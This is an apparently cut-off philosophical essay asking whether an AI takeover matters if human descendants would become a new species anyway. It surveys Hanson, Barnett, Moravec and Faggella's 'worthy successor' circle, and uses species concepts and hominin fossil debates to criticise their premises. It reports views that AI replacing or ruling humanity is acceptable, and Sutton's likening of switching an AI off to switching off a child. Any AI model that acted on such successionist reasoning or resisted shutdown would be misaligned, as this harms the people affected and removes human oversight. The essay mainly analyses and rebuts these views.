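# If our descendants will be a new species anyway, does an AI takeover matter?

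## The argument and its premises

Most public debate about advanced artificial intelligence assumes that losing control of the future to machines would be a catastrophe. A small number of economists, philosophers and engineers doubt this, partly because of how different our descendants will be from us. People living a hundred thousand years from now will not speak our languages or keep our customs, and later generations may not have bodies like ours. If strangers will inherit the world anyway, it is not obvious why anyone should mind if those strangers are machines.

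In this debate, a successor is any population, biological or artificial, that replaces present humanity as the main shaper of the future. One way this could happen is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the future without humanity's agreement, whether or not any humans survive. If the people affected agree to the transfer of control, it is a handover.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

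1. Given time, our descendants will differ from us as much as one species differs from another, in body or in values, with or without AI.
2. Descendants that different are not "us", so something else replaces present humanity in any case.
3. AIs that took over would be humanity's successors in the same sense.
4. Nothing else about a takeover makes it worse.

If all four hold, an AI takeover is no worse than the replacement of humanity that would happen anyway. Call this the indifference conclusion.

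Premise 1 covers changes in both bodies and values. Bodies evolve over many thousands of years, while values can change substantially within a few centuries. Some of that change is value drift, meaning change in what a population cares about that does not come from its members reflecting and finding better reasons. The economist Robin Hanson, who has defended parts of the argument for years, thinks values are about to change much faster. He argues that cultures have changed roughly in step with technology and the economy, both of which he expects to speed up enormously over the next century or so. If he is right, people alive today might meet descendants whose values seem strange to them, even without an AI takeover. Even opponents of the argument tend to accept some version of premise 1. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes the keenest advocates of replacement in Vox's *The people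 who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), rejects their programme but agrees that nobody can expect human beings to look the same in a thousand or a million years.

Premise 2 depends on what "us" means. If it means the individuals alive today, nearly all of them will be dead in a century, regardless of evolution. If it means *Homo sapiens*, the replacement can't happen until our descendants have evolved into a new species. If it means whoever carries on certain values or a certain way of life, the replacement could come early, late or never. An argument that switches between these meanings will look stronger than it is.

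In the thin sense of "successor" given above, premise 3 is true by definition, because anything that ran the world after us would be our successor, whether AIs or fungi. The argument needs a thicker sense, in which AIs are related to us roughly as our distant descendants would be. Hanson offers one in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), where he calls future AIs "literally our descendants".

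The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is easy to leave unstated. A species can change over thousands of generations without any one generation noticing, whereas a takeover could happen within a single lifetime, against the wishes of nearly everyone, and could kill eight billion people. It could also leave the world to systems that feel nothing, or fix in place a set of goals that no one can later correct. Anyone who thinks even one of these matters cannot accept the indifference conclusion in full, whatever they think of the other three premises.

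Disputes about AI risk are seldom about a premise of this kind. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They collected 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. The two camps disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Across all topics, speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise. One podcast is a narrow sample. Still, the indifference argument challenges the value premise that LeCun and Yampolskiy share, so better forecasts alone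 will not settle it.

### Strong and weak conclusions

The strong conclusion is that a takeover would make no difference to how good or bad things are. The named writers who come closest to making the argument do not draw this conclusion.

Hanson's main claim is about why people fear AI. He worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and remembers people talking about AI quite differently then. In the Quillette essay, he guesses that recent advances made human-level AI seem real and set off an old instinct against powerful and unfamiliar others. He thinks people now picture AIs as an alien invasion when they should picture a strange future generation. This explanation doesn't establish what they would lose, and a fear can have a disreputable origin and still be correct. Hanson also doesn't tell readers to accept being killed. He argues separately that AIs are unlikely to want to kill everyone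 or to be able to, partly because in 2023 he put them at least decades away from replacing humans on most job tasks. That part of the reassurance has aged badly. By November 2026, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reported in *Handing over humanity* that many circles in San Francisco were discussing self-improving AI as perhaps a few months away.

Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, holds a different weak conclusion, about value. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom estimated that a civilization spread across space could support more than 10^23 human lives, and concluded that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs the billions of lives that faster technology might save. Barnett replies that this reasoning applies to an asteroid but not to AI. An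 asteroid that killed everyone might also end the prospect of any intelligent life spreading from Earth, whereas AIs that killed everyone would remain, and would probably build a civilization and expand. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement" and says it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but a local and short-term one.

So Barnett rejects premise 4 for people now alive. He would delay AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not delay it by a decade to cut the risk by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom faster medicine might have saved would die in the meantime. He comes close to indifference only about the very long run, because he thinks nobody can predict effects over billions of years and a delay might only postpone an AI-controlled world that was coming anyway.

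Ignorance is weaker support than it seems, because not knowing which of two futures is better is different from knowing that they are equally good. If there is a real chance that an AI civilization would be worth much less than a human one, and no matching chance that it would be worth much more, then Bostrom's enormous number returns to the calculation, discounted but still enormous. Barnett can answer that the chances do match, or that no policy now could durably change the outcome, but either answer needs an argument.

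Successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good, often goes beyond indifference. A person who thinks machines would be *better* heirs agrees with the critics that something besides the change of species matters in a takeover, but thinks it counts in the takeover's favor.

### The ancestry of the idea

The thought is almost as old as the theory of evolution. In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler later drew on it for his novel *Erewhon*. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and selected by their usefulness to humans. He asked what creature would next rule the earth and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that the machines would be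 free of jealousy, avarice and shame, and that humans would become to them what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off for it.

Up to this point the letter could pass for successionism, even in describing the machines as morally superior. But Butler ends by calling for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He adds that if people say this is impossible, that only proves their servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this, but the letter shows that someone can accept that machines will succeed us, and even that life under them might be comfortable, and still reject the conclusion.

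Butler expected the change in "the course of ages". Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected it within a century. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argued that humans already depend on culture, a growing stock of information kept outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can pass that culture from one generation of machines to the next without depending on human biology.

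Moravec (1989), an article in *After Life* drawn from the book, gives the arithmetic behind his dates. He estimated that matching the human retina takes about a billion computer instructions per second, and he multiplied this by 10,000 to get ten trillion for a whole brain. Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. Moravec was disappointed by the idea of being upstaged by artificial progeny and sitting there while ultra-intelligent machines explained their discoveries in baby-talk, and he wanted people to have a way to join in.

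In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected people to replace worn-out organs first, then add to their brains, and eventually replace every part of body and brain. Because people would by then have made themselves into machines, he saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". He concluded that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children".

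Minsky's picture makes premise 3 seem easy to accept because someone changes piece by piece but exists throughout. It gives the premise much less support in the case that matters for a takeover, where a company builds an AI from scratch and the AI takes charge while humans stay as they were. Minsky used Moravec's phrase "mind-children" for both cases.

### Who holds related views now

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Samuel covered it for Vox. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity is one torch carrying the flame, and that a better torch may be possible. This is the stronger kind of successionism. His case depends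 on the machines being worth more than we are, which he has criteria for judging, and he would not want an AI that fell short to replace us.

Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found less agreement than the programme suggested. Some guests were transhumanists, who want to improve the human species and keep some version of it going. Others hoped for descendants who leave humanity behind. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then direct its own evolution, and he accepted that only a select group of humans would make it through. A researcher from one of the major AI companies came closest to indifference. He said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This is a version of premise 3 in which human writing replaces biological descent.

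Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe, and points to guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US AI policy. Attendance is weak evidence of belief, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke at the same event to say that AI should remain a tool. Samuel also cites a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a leading accelerationist "you cannot outaccelerate me", but this reads more like banter than a statement of belief.

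Statements by several named people are better evidence. The accelerationist was Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded "effective accelerationism" in 2022, and he has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to biology. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* includes the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, spoke at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015 and called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 2025, compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to switch a child off. When pressed on whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. The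 biologist Richard Dawkins told a forum in Seoul in September 2026 that AI could possibly carry on human culture after human extinction, Thu Vân reports in *AI may one day carry torch of human culture, says Richard Dawkins*. Raising this possibility doesn't mean he would be content with it.

The essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes this view's appeal among people who build AI to discomfort. They want to believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good, but the risks make it hard to believe all of this at once. Seeing the replacement of humans as progress relieves the discomfort. This may well be why the idea spreads, but the explanation has the same limit as Hanson's account of fear, because a belief can be convenient or instinctive and still be true.

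By late 2026, discussion had shifted towards handover. The investor Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, describes a new Silicon Valley word for the idea that humanity will, or should, give AI control of its future, gently and by choice. Teslo quotes someone building AI at one of the big labs who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee does not prefer this, but he sees no other option after superintelligence and fears it less than everyone dying. Barnett objects to AIs seizing power by force, but thinks a willing transfer through law and trade would probably be good, or at least neutral. The future the lab employee expects would probably not be a handover, because a handover needs the agreement of the people affected, and reluctant acceptance by a few thousand engineers is not enough. If nobody asks the other eight billion people, even a gentle transfer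 would be a takeover.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of these movements, objects that the label obscures a larger group. Torres says that most adherents of Silicon Valley's dominant worldview want posthumans to take over from our species, perhaps very soon, but that many of them reject successionism. They want the posthumans to be transformed humans, themselves included, and they want an AI that obeys them well enough to make the transformation possible. They accept the replacement of *Homo sapiens* but deny premise 3, because they don't think a machine that merely comes after them is a successor in the sense that matters.

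## When changed descendants count as a new species

The people Torres describes disagree with the successionists about machines, but both groups expect *Homo sapiens* to end. Most species that ever lived are gone, which seems to support that expectation, but a species can end in two very different ways. All its members can die without leaving descendants, or its descendants can change until biologists give them a new name. The biological version of premise 2 requires only the second kind of ending. How much follows from a new name depends on what a species is, and biologists have never agreed on that.

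### Three definitions of a species

Biologists offer more than twenty prominent definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Species*. Evolving Thoughts' *How many species concepts are there* counts 26, which reduce to about seven basic ideas. The definitions by Ernst Mayr, George Gaylord Simpson and Willi Hennig matter most here, because they differ on whether a population that changes greatly without splitting becomes a new species.

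Mayr, a zoologist, defined a species as a group of populations whose members can breed with one another in nature but not with members of other such groups. This works well for animals that live at the same time. But organisms that reproduce asexually don't form species at all under this definition, even though asexual reproduction is the most common kind on Earth.

The interbreeding test also fails across time. A woman alive today cannot have children with a man who died in 1700, yet nobody concludes that he belonged to another species. A defender of Mayr can make the test hypothetical and ask whether the two could have had fertile children if they had lived at the same time. But the hypothetical test can contradict itself over a long line of descent. Each generation could breed with the next, so generation 1 is the same species as generation 2, generation 2 the same as generation 3, and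 so on up to generation 25,000, which must then be the same species as generation 1. Yet members of the first and last generations might be unable to have children together, which would make them two species. The contradiction arises because if A is the same species as B, and B the same as C, then A must be the same species as C, but the ability to interbreed need not carry over in this way.

Biologists know this problem from ring species, in which populations of living animals have spread around an obstacle until they form a ring. Neighbouring populations can interbreed, but distant ones cannot. A line of descent has the same structure in time instead of space, and at no point in it did parents of one species have a child of another.

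Simpson, a paleontologist, wanted a definition that would work for fossils. He defined a species as a lineage, a chain of ancestral and descendant populations, that evolves separately from other lineages and has its own role and tendencies. Taken literally, this makes an unbranched line one species however much it changes, because it stays separate from other lineages. Simpson rejected that result because it would let someone trace humans back to single-celled ancestors without ever leaving the species. He thought biologists had to cut long lines into pieces, and he admitted that the cuts would be arbitrary. The biologist Edward Wiley, who revised the definition in 1978, did not allow the cuts. Evolving Thoughts objects that Simpson's definition doesn't explain what makes something a species, but describes what happens after reproductive isolation or adaptation to a particular way of life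 has produced a species that lasts.

Hennig, an entomologist who founded the practice of classifying organisms by how their family tree branches, had the simplest rule. A species begins when a lineage splits and ends when that lineage splits again or dies out, however much it changes in between. If humanity never splits, people ten million years from now will be *Homo sapiens* even if they have gills. But if a few thousand colonists on another planet gradually lose the ability to have children with people on Earth, two new species will have replaced *Homo sapiens*, even if the billions of people on Earth haven't changed at all. Many biologists find this hard to accept and let a parent species survive a split. On their view, brown bears remained the same species after some of them gave rise to polar bears.

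So whether our descendants will be a new species if they change enough depends on how biologists define a species, and Mayr's test cannot settle it. They will be a new species under Simpson's approach, which divides an unbranched lineage into separate species, but not under Hennig's or Wiley's.

### One changing line or two species?

Paleontologists need names for their fossils, so in practice many divide a lineage that changed without branching into successive species, called chronospecies. A chronospecies ends when its descendants have changed enough to count as the next one. This is called pseudoextinction, because the lineage has not died out.

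*Paranthropus*, a group of distant human relatives with massive teeth and jaws, died out and has no living descendants. Its known fossils date from 2.8 to 1.4 million years ago, according to Live Science's *2.6 million-year-old jaw from extinct 'Nutcracker Man' is found*. A name can also disappear from the fossil record because a population's descendants changed enough to count as a new species, but in that case the population never stopped having children.

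For years a standard example of pseudoextinction in human evolution was a pair of East African species, *Australopithecus anamensis* and *Australopithecus afarensis*. The first lived from about 4.2 to 3.9 million years ago, and the second, the species of the skeleton "Lucy", from about 3.7 to 3.0 million years ago. In 2006 the paleoanthropologist William Kimbel and colleagues compared fossils from four sites in order of age: Kanapoi and Allia Bay in Kenya, Laetoli in Tanzania, and Hadar in Ethiopia. They saw trends across the whole series and argued that the two species were a single line changing over time. That year a team led by Tim White also reported 31 *A. anamensis* fossils from Ethiopia, about 4.1 million years old. Science News' *Branchless Evolution* describes these fossils as support for the controversial idea that early members of the human family evolved one at a time along a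 single line.

The weak point was the gap between the two species, from which there were very few fossils. Yohannes Haile-Selassie and his team began to fill it at Woranso-Mille, in the Afar region of Ethiopia, where they found teeth and jaws between 3.8 and 3.6 million years old that mixed features of both species. In *Phylogeny of early Australopithecus* (2010), Haile-Selassie concluded that the names "do not refer to two real species", only to earlier and later parts of one evolving line. He allowed that researchers might want to keep both names to make communication easier, which shows that a species boundary can be a matter of convenience.

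In 2016, the team found a nearly complete skull at the same site. *A 3.8-million-year-old hominin cranium from Woranso-Mille, Ethiopia* (Haile-Selassie, Melillo and colleagues, 2019) assigned it to *A. anamensis* because of its canine tooth, upper jaw and temporal bone, which surrounds the ear. Until then, researchers had known that species mainly from jaws and teeth. The skull held a brain of about 365 to 370 cubic centimetres, smaller than that of any known *A. afarensis*. It also narrowed much more behind the eyes than *A. afarensis* skulls do.

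The narrowing mattered because of a 3.9-million-year-old piece of forehead bone that other researchers had found decades earlier at Belohdelie, also in the Afar. It lacks the sharp narrowing, so Haile-Selassie and colleagues argued that it probably belonged to *A. afarensis*. If they are right, *A. afarensis* already existed 100,000 years before the owner of the new *A. anamensis* skull was born. *A. afarensis* must then have split off from *A. anamensis* while other members of the older species carried on, rather than the whole species turning into *A. afarensis*, as Scientific American's *The Face of the Earliest Human Ancestor, Revealed* explains.

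The case for a split is thin. It depends entirely on the forehead bone from Belohdelie, as Scientific American points out, and researchers have only one *A. anamensis* forehead to compare it with. Other members of *A. anamensis* may have had foreheads like the Belohdelie one. *"Lucy" Redux* (Kimbel and Delezene, 2009), a review of research on *A. afarensis*, had assigned the bone to *A. afarensis* only tentatively.

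Haile-Selassie and colleagues say that their evidence does not refute the idea that *A. anamensis* was the direct ancestor of *A. afarensis*. Three months before the skull's publication, Parins-Fukuchi, Greiner and colleagues (2019) had found quantitative support for that idea in *Phylogeny, ancestors, and anagenesis in the hominin fossil record*. A species can go on living beside its direct descendant, as brown bears do with polar bears.

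Opinion has moved towards seeing human evolution more generally as branching. Carol Ward, one of Kimbel's co-authors in 2006, wrote in January 2026 that researchers can no longer accept a single lineage of species progressing towards modern humans, according to Live Science. She was commenting on a newly described *Paranthropus* jaw, so her remark does not settle the case of *A. anamensis* and *A. afarensis*.

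Within nine years, Haile-Selassie went from thinking the two names marked parts of one line to thinking they marked two species that lived at the same time. He had a good reason to change his mind, because it is a question of fact whether a population split. But the answer makes no difference to what any of these animals' lives were like, or to how well they cared for their young. If *A. anamensis* did change into *A. afarensis* without a split, no generation met a disaster that we could call the end of its species.

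### How long a species lasts

The futures researcher Anders Sandberg writes in The Conversation that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years and that *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000. If we were a typical species, we would have about 700,000 years left, or 25,000 generations of 28 years each. So if evolution does replace us, it will be very far in the future, unless technology speeds it up.

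Even this figure is only a rough guide. An average can't predict how long a particular species will last, and a species with farms, medicine and eight billion members isn't a typical mammal. The lifetimes also depend partly on where paleontologists divide one species from the next. *A. anamensis* lasted about 400,000 years if it lived from 4.2 to 3.8 million years ago, and *A. afarensis* lasted about 900,000 if it lived from 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago. If we count them as one species, as Haile-Selassie's 2010 conclusion would allow, its lifetime was 1.2 million years.

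Technology could make the process much faster. People may change their own bodies and minds with drugs, implants or genetic engineering, and pass some of the changes on to their children. Natural selection depends on useful mutations appearing and spreading over many generations, but engineers could in principle introduce many changes in one. If the changes prevented enhanced people from having children with everyone else, a new species in Mayr's sense might appear within centuries.

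Sandberg thinks the most likely outcome is that humanity splits into many species. Some people would refuse enhancement on principle, even if it became as cheap and common as mobile phones, and would come to see themselves as the "real humans". The most enhanced would change with every generation or upgrade until they became one or more posthuman species. Settling space could also split humanity without anyone intending it, because colonists many years' travel from Earth would rarely have children with people back home, and each colony would adapt to its own conditions.

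A split would be awkward for premise 2, which assumes that something else will replace present humanity in any case. Unless we adopt Hennig's rule, the unenhanced humans could remain *Homo sapiens* and live alongside the new species. They might no longer run the world, so posthumans could still be successors in the sense used here, but *Homo sapiens* would still exist. Sandberg compares these holdouts to the Amish, whose way of life survives within the United States and under its protection. If biological humans do eventually die out, he expects the most likely reason, apart from the threats we face now, to be a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between them and other posthuman species. Such an extinction would resemble that of *Paranthropus*. It would also result partly from choices, so the fact that species come and go does not make it inevitable.

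Sandberg also considers people who copy their minds into computers, a step he describes as leaving the animal kingdom altogether. None of the definitions above was made for such beings. Like bacteria, software minds that copy themselves would not be a species by Mayr's test. Biologists could extend one of the other definitions to cover them, but that would be a choice about how to use the word "species".

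### Changed values do not make a new species

Premise 1 allows our descendants to differ from us "in body or in values", but these are different processes. A slave trader and an abolitionist in eighteenth-century London disagreed about one of the most serious moral questions there is, yet they belonged to the same species, and their children could have married. Even if values change as fast as Hanson expects, the people who hold the new ones will still be *Homo sapiens* by every definition above.

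The point holds for much larger changes too. Before Darwin, naturalists could think of each species as having an essence, a set of features that all its members share and nothing else has. Evolution makes such features very unlikely, because mutation can remove a trait from any member of a species, and related species inherit many of the same traits. Most biologists now hold that a species is a historical line, and that an organism belongs to it through ancestry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that humans are not essentially rational, social or ethical beings, since someone can be born without any of these features and still be human. A population that no longer cared about justice or beauty could still be *Homo sapiens* as long as it continued the line.

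A group could also become a new species while changing very little else. Imagine that a harmless rearrangement of chromosomes spreads through an isolated colony until its members can no longer have fertile children with anyone outside. They still have the same languages, friends and ideas of right and wrong. They would be a new species under Mayr's definition, but it is hard to see what anyone would mourn, except that some couples could not have fertile children together.

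Differences in values can help start a split. Sandberg's "real humans" refuse enhancement because of their beliefs, and if they and enhanced people stopped having children together for long enough, their bodies would diverge. The new species would result from the long separation, so a disagreement that people settle within a few generations would not produce one. Even if our great-grandchildren have values that seem strange to us, that alone won't make them a new species.

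### The argument from convention

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin called the term "species" one "arbitrarily given for the sake of convenience" and saw no essential difference between a species and a variety. He told the botanist Joseph Hooker in 1856 that naturalists disagreed so much about species because they were trying to define something that can't be defined.

If he was even partly right, the word "species" cannot settle the moral question that people on both sides of the debate over AI want it to settle. Suppose that humanity never splits, and that two committees of biologists look back from the distant future. One decides that *Homo sapiens* ended half a million years after our time and gives everyone later a new name. The other keeps the old name throughout. They disagree only about the name, and agree about every birth and death, what people in each period felt and valued,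 and who descended from whom. If the end of our species were a tragedy, or ended any duty to care about what came next, the first committee would have created the tragedy or ended the duty by choosing a name. That can't be right, so whatever matters about these descendants must lie in the facts on which the committees agree.

The name *Australopithecus afarensis* has this kind of history. Kimbel and Delezene describe how Donald Johanson first thought that the fossils from Hadar belonged to more than one species, until Tim White persuaded him to treat them, and those from Laetoli, as one very variable species. Mary Leakey, who had led the work at Laetoli, objected to placing it in *Australopithecus* and withdrew her name from the 1978 article announcing it, so late that the publishers had to reprint the whole run. In 1999 an international commission ruled that the name *afarensis* should stand.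 How many populations lived at Hadar is a question of fact, but fossils could not have settled which name the commission should keep.

Moral and practical aims sometimes affect which definition of a species people choose. Definitions based on unique ancestry tend to recognize many more species than Mayr's does, and some biologists prefer Mayr's for conservation because they fear that a longer list would spread limited money too thinly. That may be sensible, but if people choose a definition partly because of what they want to protect, it is circular to then treat the definition as an independent reason for protecting it.

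One reply is that conventional lines often do matter. People don't change much on the day they turn eighteen, yet the law then lets them vote, and few people think this is a mistake. But lawmakers chose that age as a workable stand-in for maturity, and we can criticize it if it serves that purpose badly. Biologists draw the lines between species to sort organisms and study how they evolve, so there is no reason to expect those lines to mark where concern for others should stop.

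A gradual change can add up to a terrible loss, just as day becomes night without an exact moment when one turns into the other. A more serious worry about the argument from convention is that it implies such losses don't matter, but it doesn't. If our descendants slowly lost the ability to feel anything, that loss would matter enormously, and it would matter just as much if biologists still called them *Homo sapiens*.

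Some things about species are not matters of convention. Darwin thought that the groups were real, unlike constellations, which people make by drawing lines between unrelated stars. Philosophers who doubt that "species" names a single kind of thing still accept that the line of organisms we call *Homo sapiens* exists. Whether two populations living at the same time can interbreed is also a matter of fact. But that fact doesn't settle what they owe each other, just as two people don't owe each other less because they can't have children together.

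For premise 2, this means that our descendants being a new species is not a reason to think they will not be us in any sense that should change how much we care about them. A defender of the indifference conclusion has to identify something else that our distant descendants will lack, such as our values or any memory of us. They also have to show that our descendants will lack it, and that its loss matters as much as what people would lose in an AI takeover.

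The same reasoning weakens one objection to AI. If the only thing wrong with a world run by machines is that they would not be *Homo sapiens*, the objection applies equally to our own descendants once biologists classify them as a new species. Most people who say this probably have a better objection in mind. They may mean that machines might feel nothing, or that a takeover would involve killing people, and neither objection depends on the name of a species. Or they may mean that our descendants, however much they change, will belong to an unbroken human line and that AIs will not. Whether that is true depends on what counts as descent.

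## Whether AIs would be humanity's descendants

In ordinary biology, a person's descendants are their children, grandchildren and so on. Hanson thinks this definition is too narrow, and his case for a wider one is the fullest defence of premise 3. In his Quillette essay, he argues roughly as follows.

1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour, whether or not they consist of DNA.
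2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture.
3. People want AIs that can interact with them and share their world, so they are giving AIs human culture, including laughter, love, art, markets, law and democracy.
4. When AIs help to build better AIs, they will tend to pass these things on.
5. AIs therefore carry our genes and are literally our descendants. Natural selection favours instincts to help descendants, even very different ones, so an instinct to fight AIs is a "huge evolutionary mistake".

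### What counts as a gene

The definition in step 1 is circular. You have to know who your descendants are to work out what your genes are, but step 5 uses your genes to work out who your descendants are. Hanson could fix this by defining a gene as anything in you that shapes your behaviour and can pass to something else, and a descendant as whatever receives it.

The repaired definition is too broad. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a reply to Hanson on a blog about cultural evolution, argues that it would make the bacteria that leave our gut our descendants. It would also make anyone who picks up a habit from you your descendant. Parents who learn slang from their teenage children would be descendants of their own children, and people who pick up phrases from a chatbot would be descendants of the chatbot. Biological descent can't run in both directions. Hanson needs descent to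 run one way, because he contrasts rivals who live alongside us with generations who come after us. Cultural transmission doesn't provide that order, since people constantly learn from their contemporaries, who may also be their rivals.

One reader of Hanson's post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objects that evolutionary biologists almost always use "gene" to mean DNA and "descendant" to mean biological offspring. Hanson can use the words more broadly, and many researchers do study culture as something that evolves. But what biologists know about selection and descendants comes from studying DNA and biological offspring, so he would need separate evidence that it also holds for the broader meanings.

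Step 2 is hard to assess because nearly all human behaviour depends on both DNA and culture. A child needs other people to learn Portuguese and a human brain to learn any language at all. Asking which contributes more is like asking whether a field's area is due more to its length or its width. Culture does explain most of the *difference* between how people lived ten thousand years ago and how they live now, and this may be all Hanson means. But some items on his list are much older than that. People laugh in every known society, and babies, including those born deaf, laugh before they can talk. Text could perhaps pass on markets and democracy to a machine, but it is less clear that it can pass on laughter or love, rather than descriptions of them, because people don't get either from reading.

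Hanson's argument for step 4 is weakest after an AI takeover, which is the case that the indifference conclusion is about. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he says that AIs will think and act roughly like humans because they have to fit into social roles shaped for humans. This is plausible while humans are the customers. After a takeover, however, AIs would increasingly build other AIs to work among AIs, so the pressure to fit human roles would weaken, and it would disappear if no humans were left. Some human traits might last anyway, as customs often outlive their purpose.

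### Students, forgers and parasites

Even if AIs learn a great deal from us, whether they are our heirs depends on what they learn. A philosophy student may learn from her teacher a way of reasoning and a concern for the truth, and teach both to her own students. A forger studies a painter just as closely and may learn to reproduce every brushstroke, but he wants the buyers' money and need not care about anything the painter cared about.

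Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which contains the arguments of slave traders as well as those of abolitionists. The model can learn to predict what both would say without agreeing with either. Developers then train it further to behave in ways they prefer. How close this brings its values to human ones is an empirical question, which can't be settled by pointing out that it learned from human writing.

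Parasites can learn from their hosts too. Village indigobirds, small African songbirds, lay their eggs in the nests of another species, the red-billed firefinch. The firefinches raise the chicks, which does some harm to their own young, and the male indigobirds learn firefinch songs and sing them as adults. A male indigobird therefore gets something that shapes its behaviour from the birds that raised it, so it counts as their descendant under the repaired definition. No biologist would call it that, and it does nothing to continue the firefinch line, however well it sings.

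According to the blog that carries *Are AIs really our descendants?*, culture can behave like a parasite. A gene made of DNA passes from parent to child, so it usually spreads only if its carriers have children. An idea can spread between strangers, so it can do well even if the people who hold it have no children. The blog's claim that this explains modern low birth rates is poorly supported, since it offers no data and doesn't test other explanations such as contraception or the cost of raising children. But the mechanism is real, and AI would take it further. Once machines can pass culture to other machines, as Moravec expected, culture will no longer need human carriers, and "our genes" in Hanson's sense could flourish after every human had died.

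### What natural selection favours

Biologists have a precise account of when selection favours helping others, known as Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping tends to spread when

*rB* > *C*

where *B* is the benefit to the one who receives help and *C* is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a parent and child, *r* is one half. For an aunt and her sister's child, it is a quarter, so selection can favour helping a niece, who is not a descendant at all. An AI has no DNA, so *r* is zero, and no benefit to the AI, however large, can outweigh even a small cost to the person who helps it. Selection on DNA could favour helping AIs only if they helped people in return.

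Selection also does not favour kindness to just any strange creature in the nest. Cuckoos lay eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and the cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' own eggs and young over the side. Many reed warblers throw out eggs that look different from their own. This instinct against strangeness spread over many generations because it protected the birds' young, so birds that had it left more descendants.

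Selection on culture could have the opposite effect, since ideas that spread through AIs might become more common than ideas that don't. *Are AIs really our descendants?* argues that humans carry several kinds of inheritance, and that we have to say which one we mean before talking about descendants or generations. It describes resistance to AI as the expected response when one line of inheritance threatens another, rather than as an evolutionary mistake. If AIs carried on our culture and wiped out everyone with human DNA, there would be no single answer to whether "our genes" had won.

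Even a clear answer to whether AIs would be humanity's descendants would not settle what people should do. Saying that selection favours a trait only means that the trait tends to become more common. A fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm to treat his patients may have dozens of children. What he did is terrible, even though it is very successful by the standard of natural selection. Hanson needs a further premise about what is worth caring about before he can move from a fact about what spreads to a conclusion about what people should do.

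He might reply that he is only correcting a mistake about who our descendants are, for people who already care about theirs. But whether the correction matters to them depends on why they care. Another comment on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* says that people rarely value descendants simply for being descendants. They are attached to particular people, and to humanity in general because its members share things such as the capacity for human-like experience. If that is right, proving that AIs are technically descendants would not change what most people care about.

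Hanson might instead be claiming only that an instinct against rivals is wrongly triggered by AIs, which he regards as our offspring. That claim doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", but it faces the same objection as his account of why people fear AI, which is that a fear can come from a crude instinct and still be correct.

### The comparison with space

In Quillette, Hanson criticizes the fear of AIs by comparing it to a fear of letting people leave Earth. He imagines someone who wants to stop them because space is so big that the people living there will eventually dominate, and might even kill everyone on Earth. Hanson answers that it may make sense to take sides once both groups exist, but that before then the space people are just one kind of descendant among others. He thinks AIs are similar, except that they will expand into a space of possible minds instead of physical space.

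The comparison works well for space because almost anyone on Earth could have grandchildren among the settlers. Hanson grants that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, nearly everyone is in that position, because nobody's children will be born as software, and only people who expect their family to move into computers could hope to be on the winning side.

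People can also reasonably prefer one side before the other exists. A family can decide not to raise a tiger in the house before the cub is born, and that is the best time to decide. If people had good evidence that settlers would come back and kill everyone on Earth, they would have a strong reason to prevent the settlement or put conditions on it, even though the killers would be their great-grandchildren. The person in Hanson's example seems foolish mainly because we assume the settlers will be peaceful.

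### Lineages and things people make

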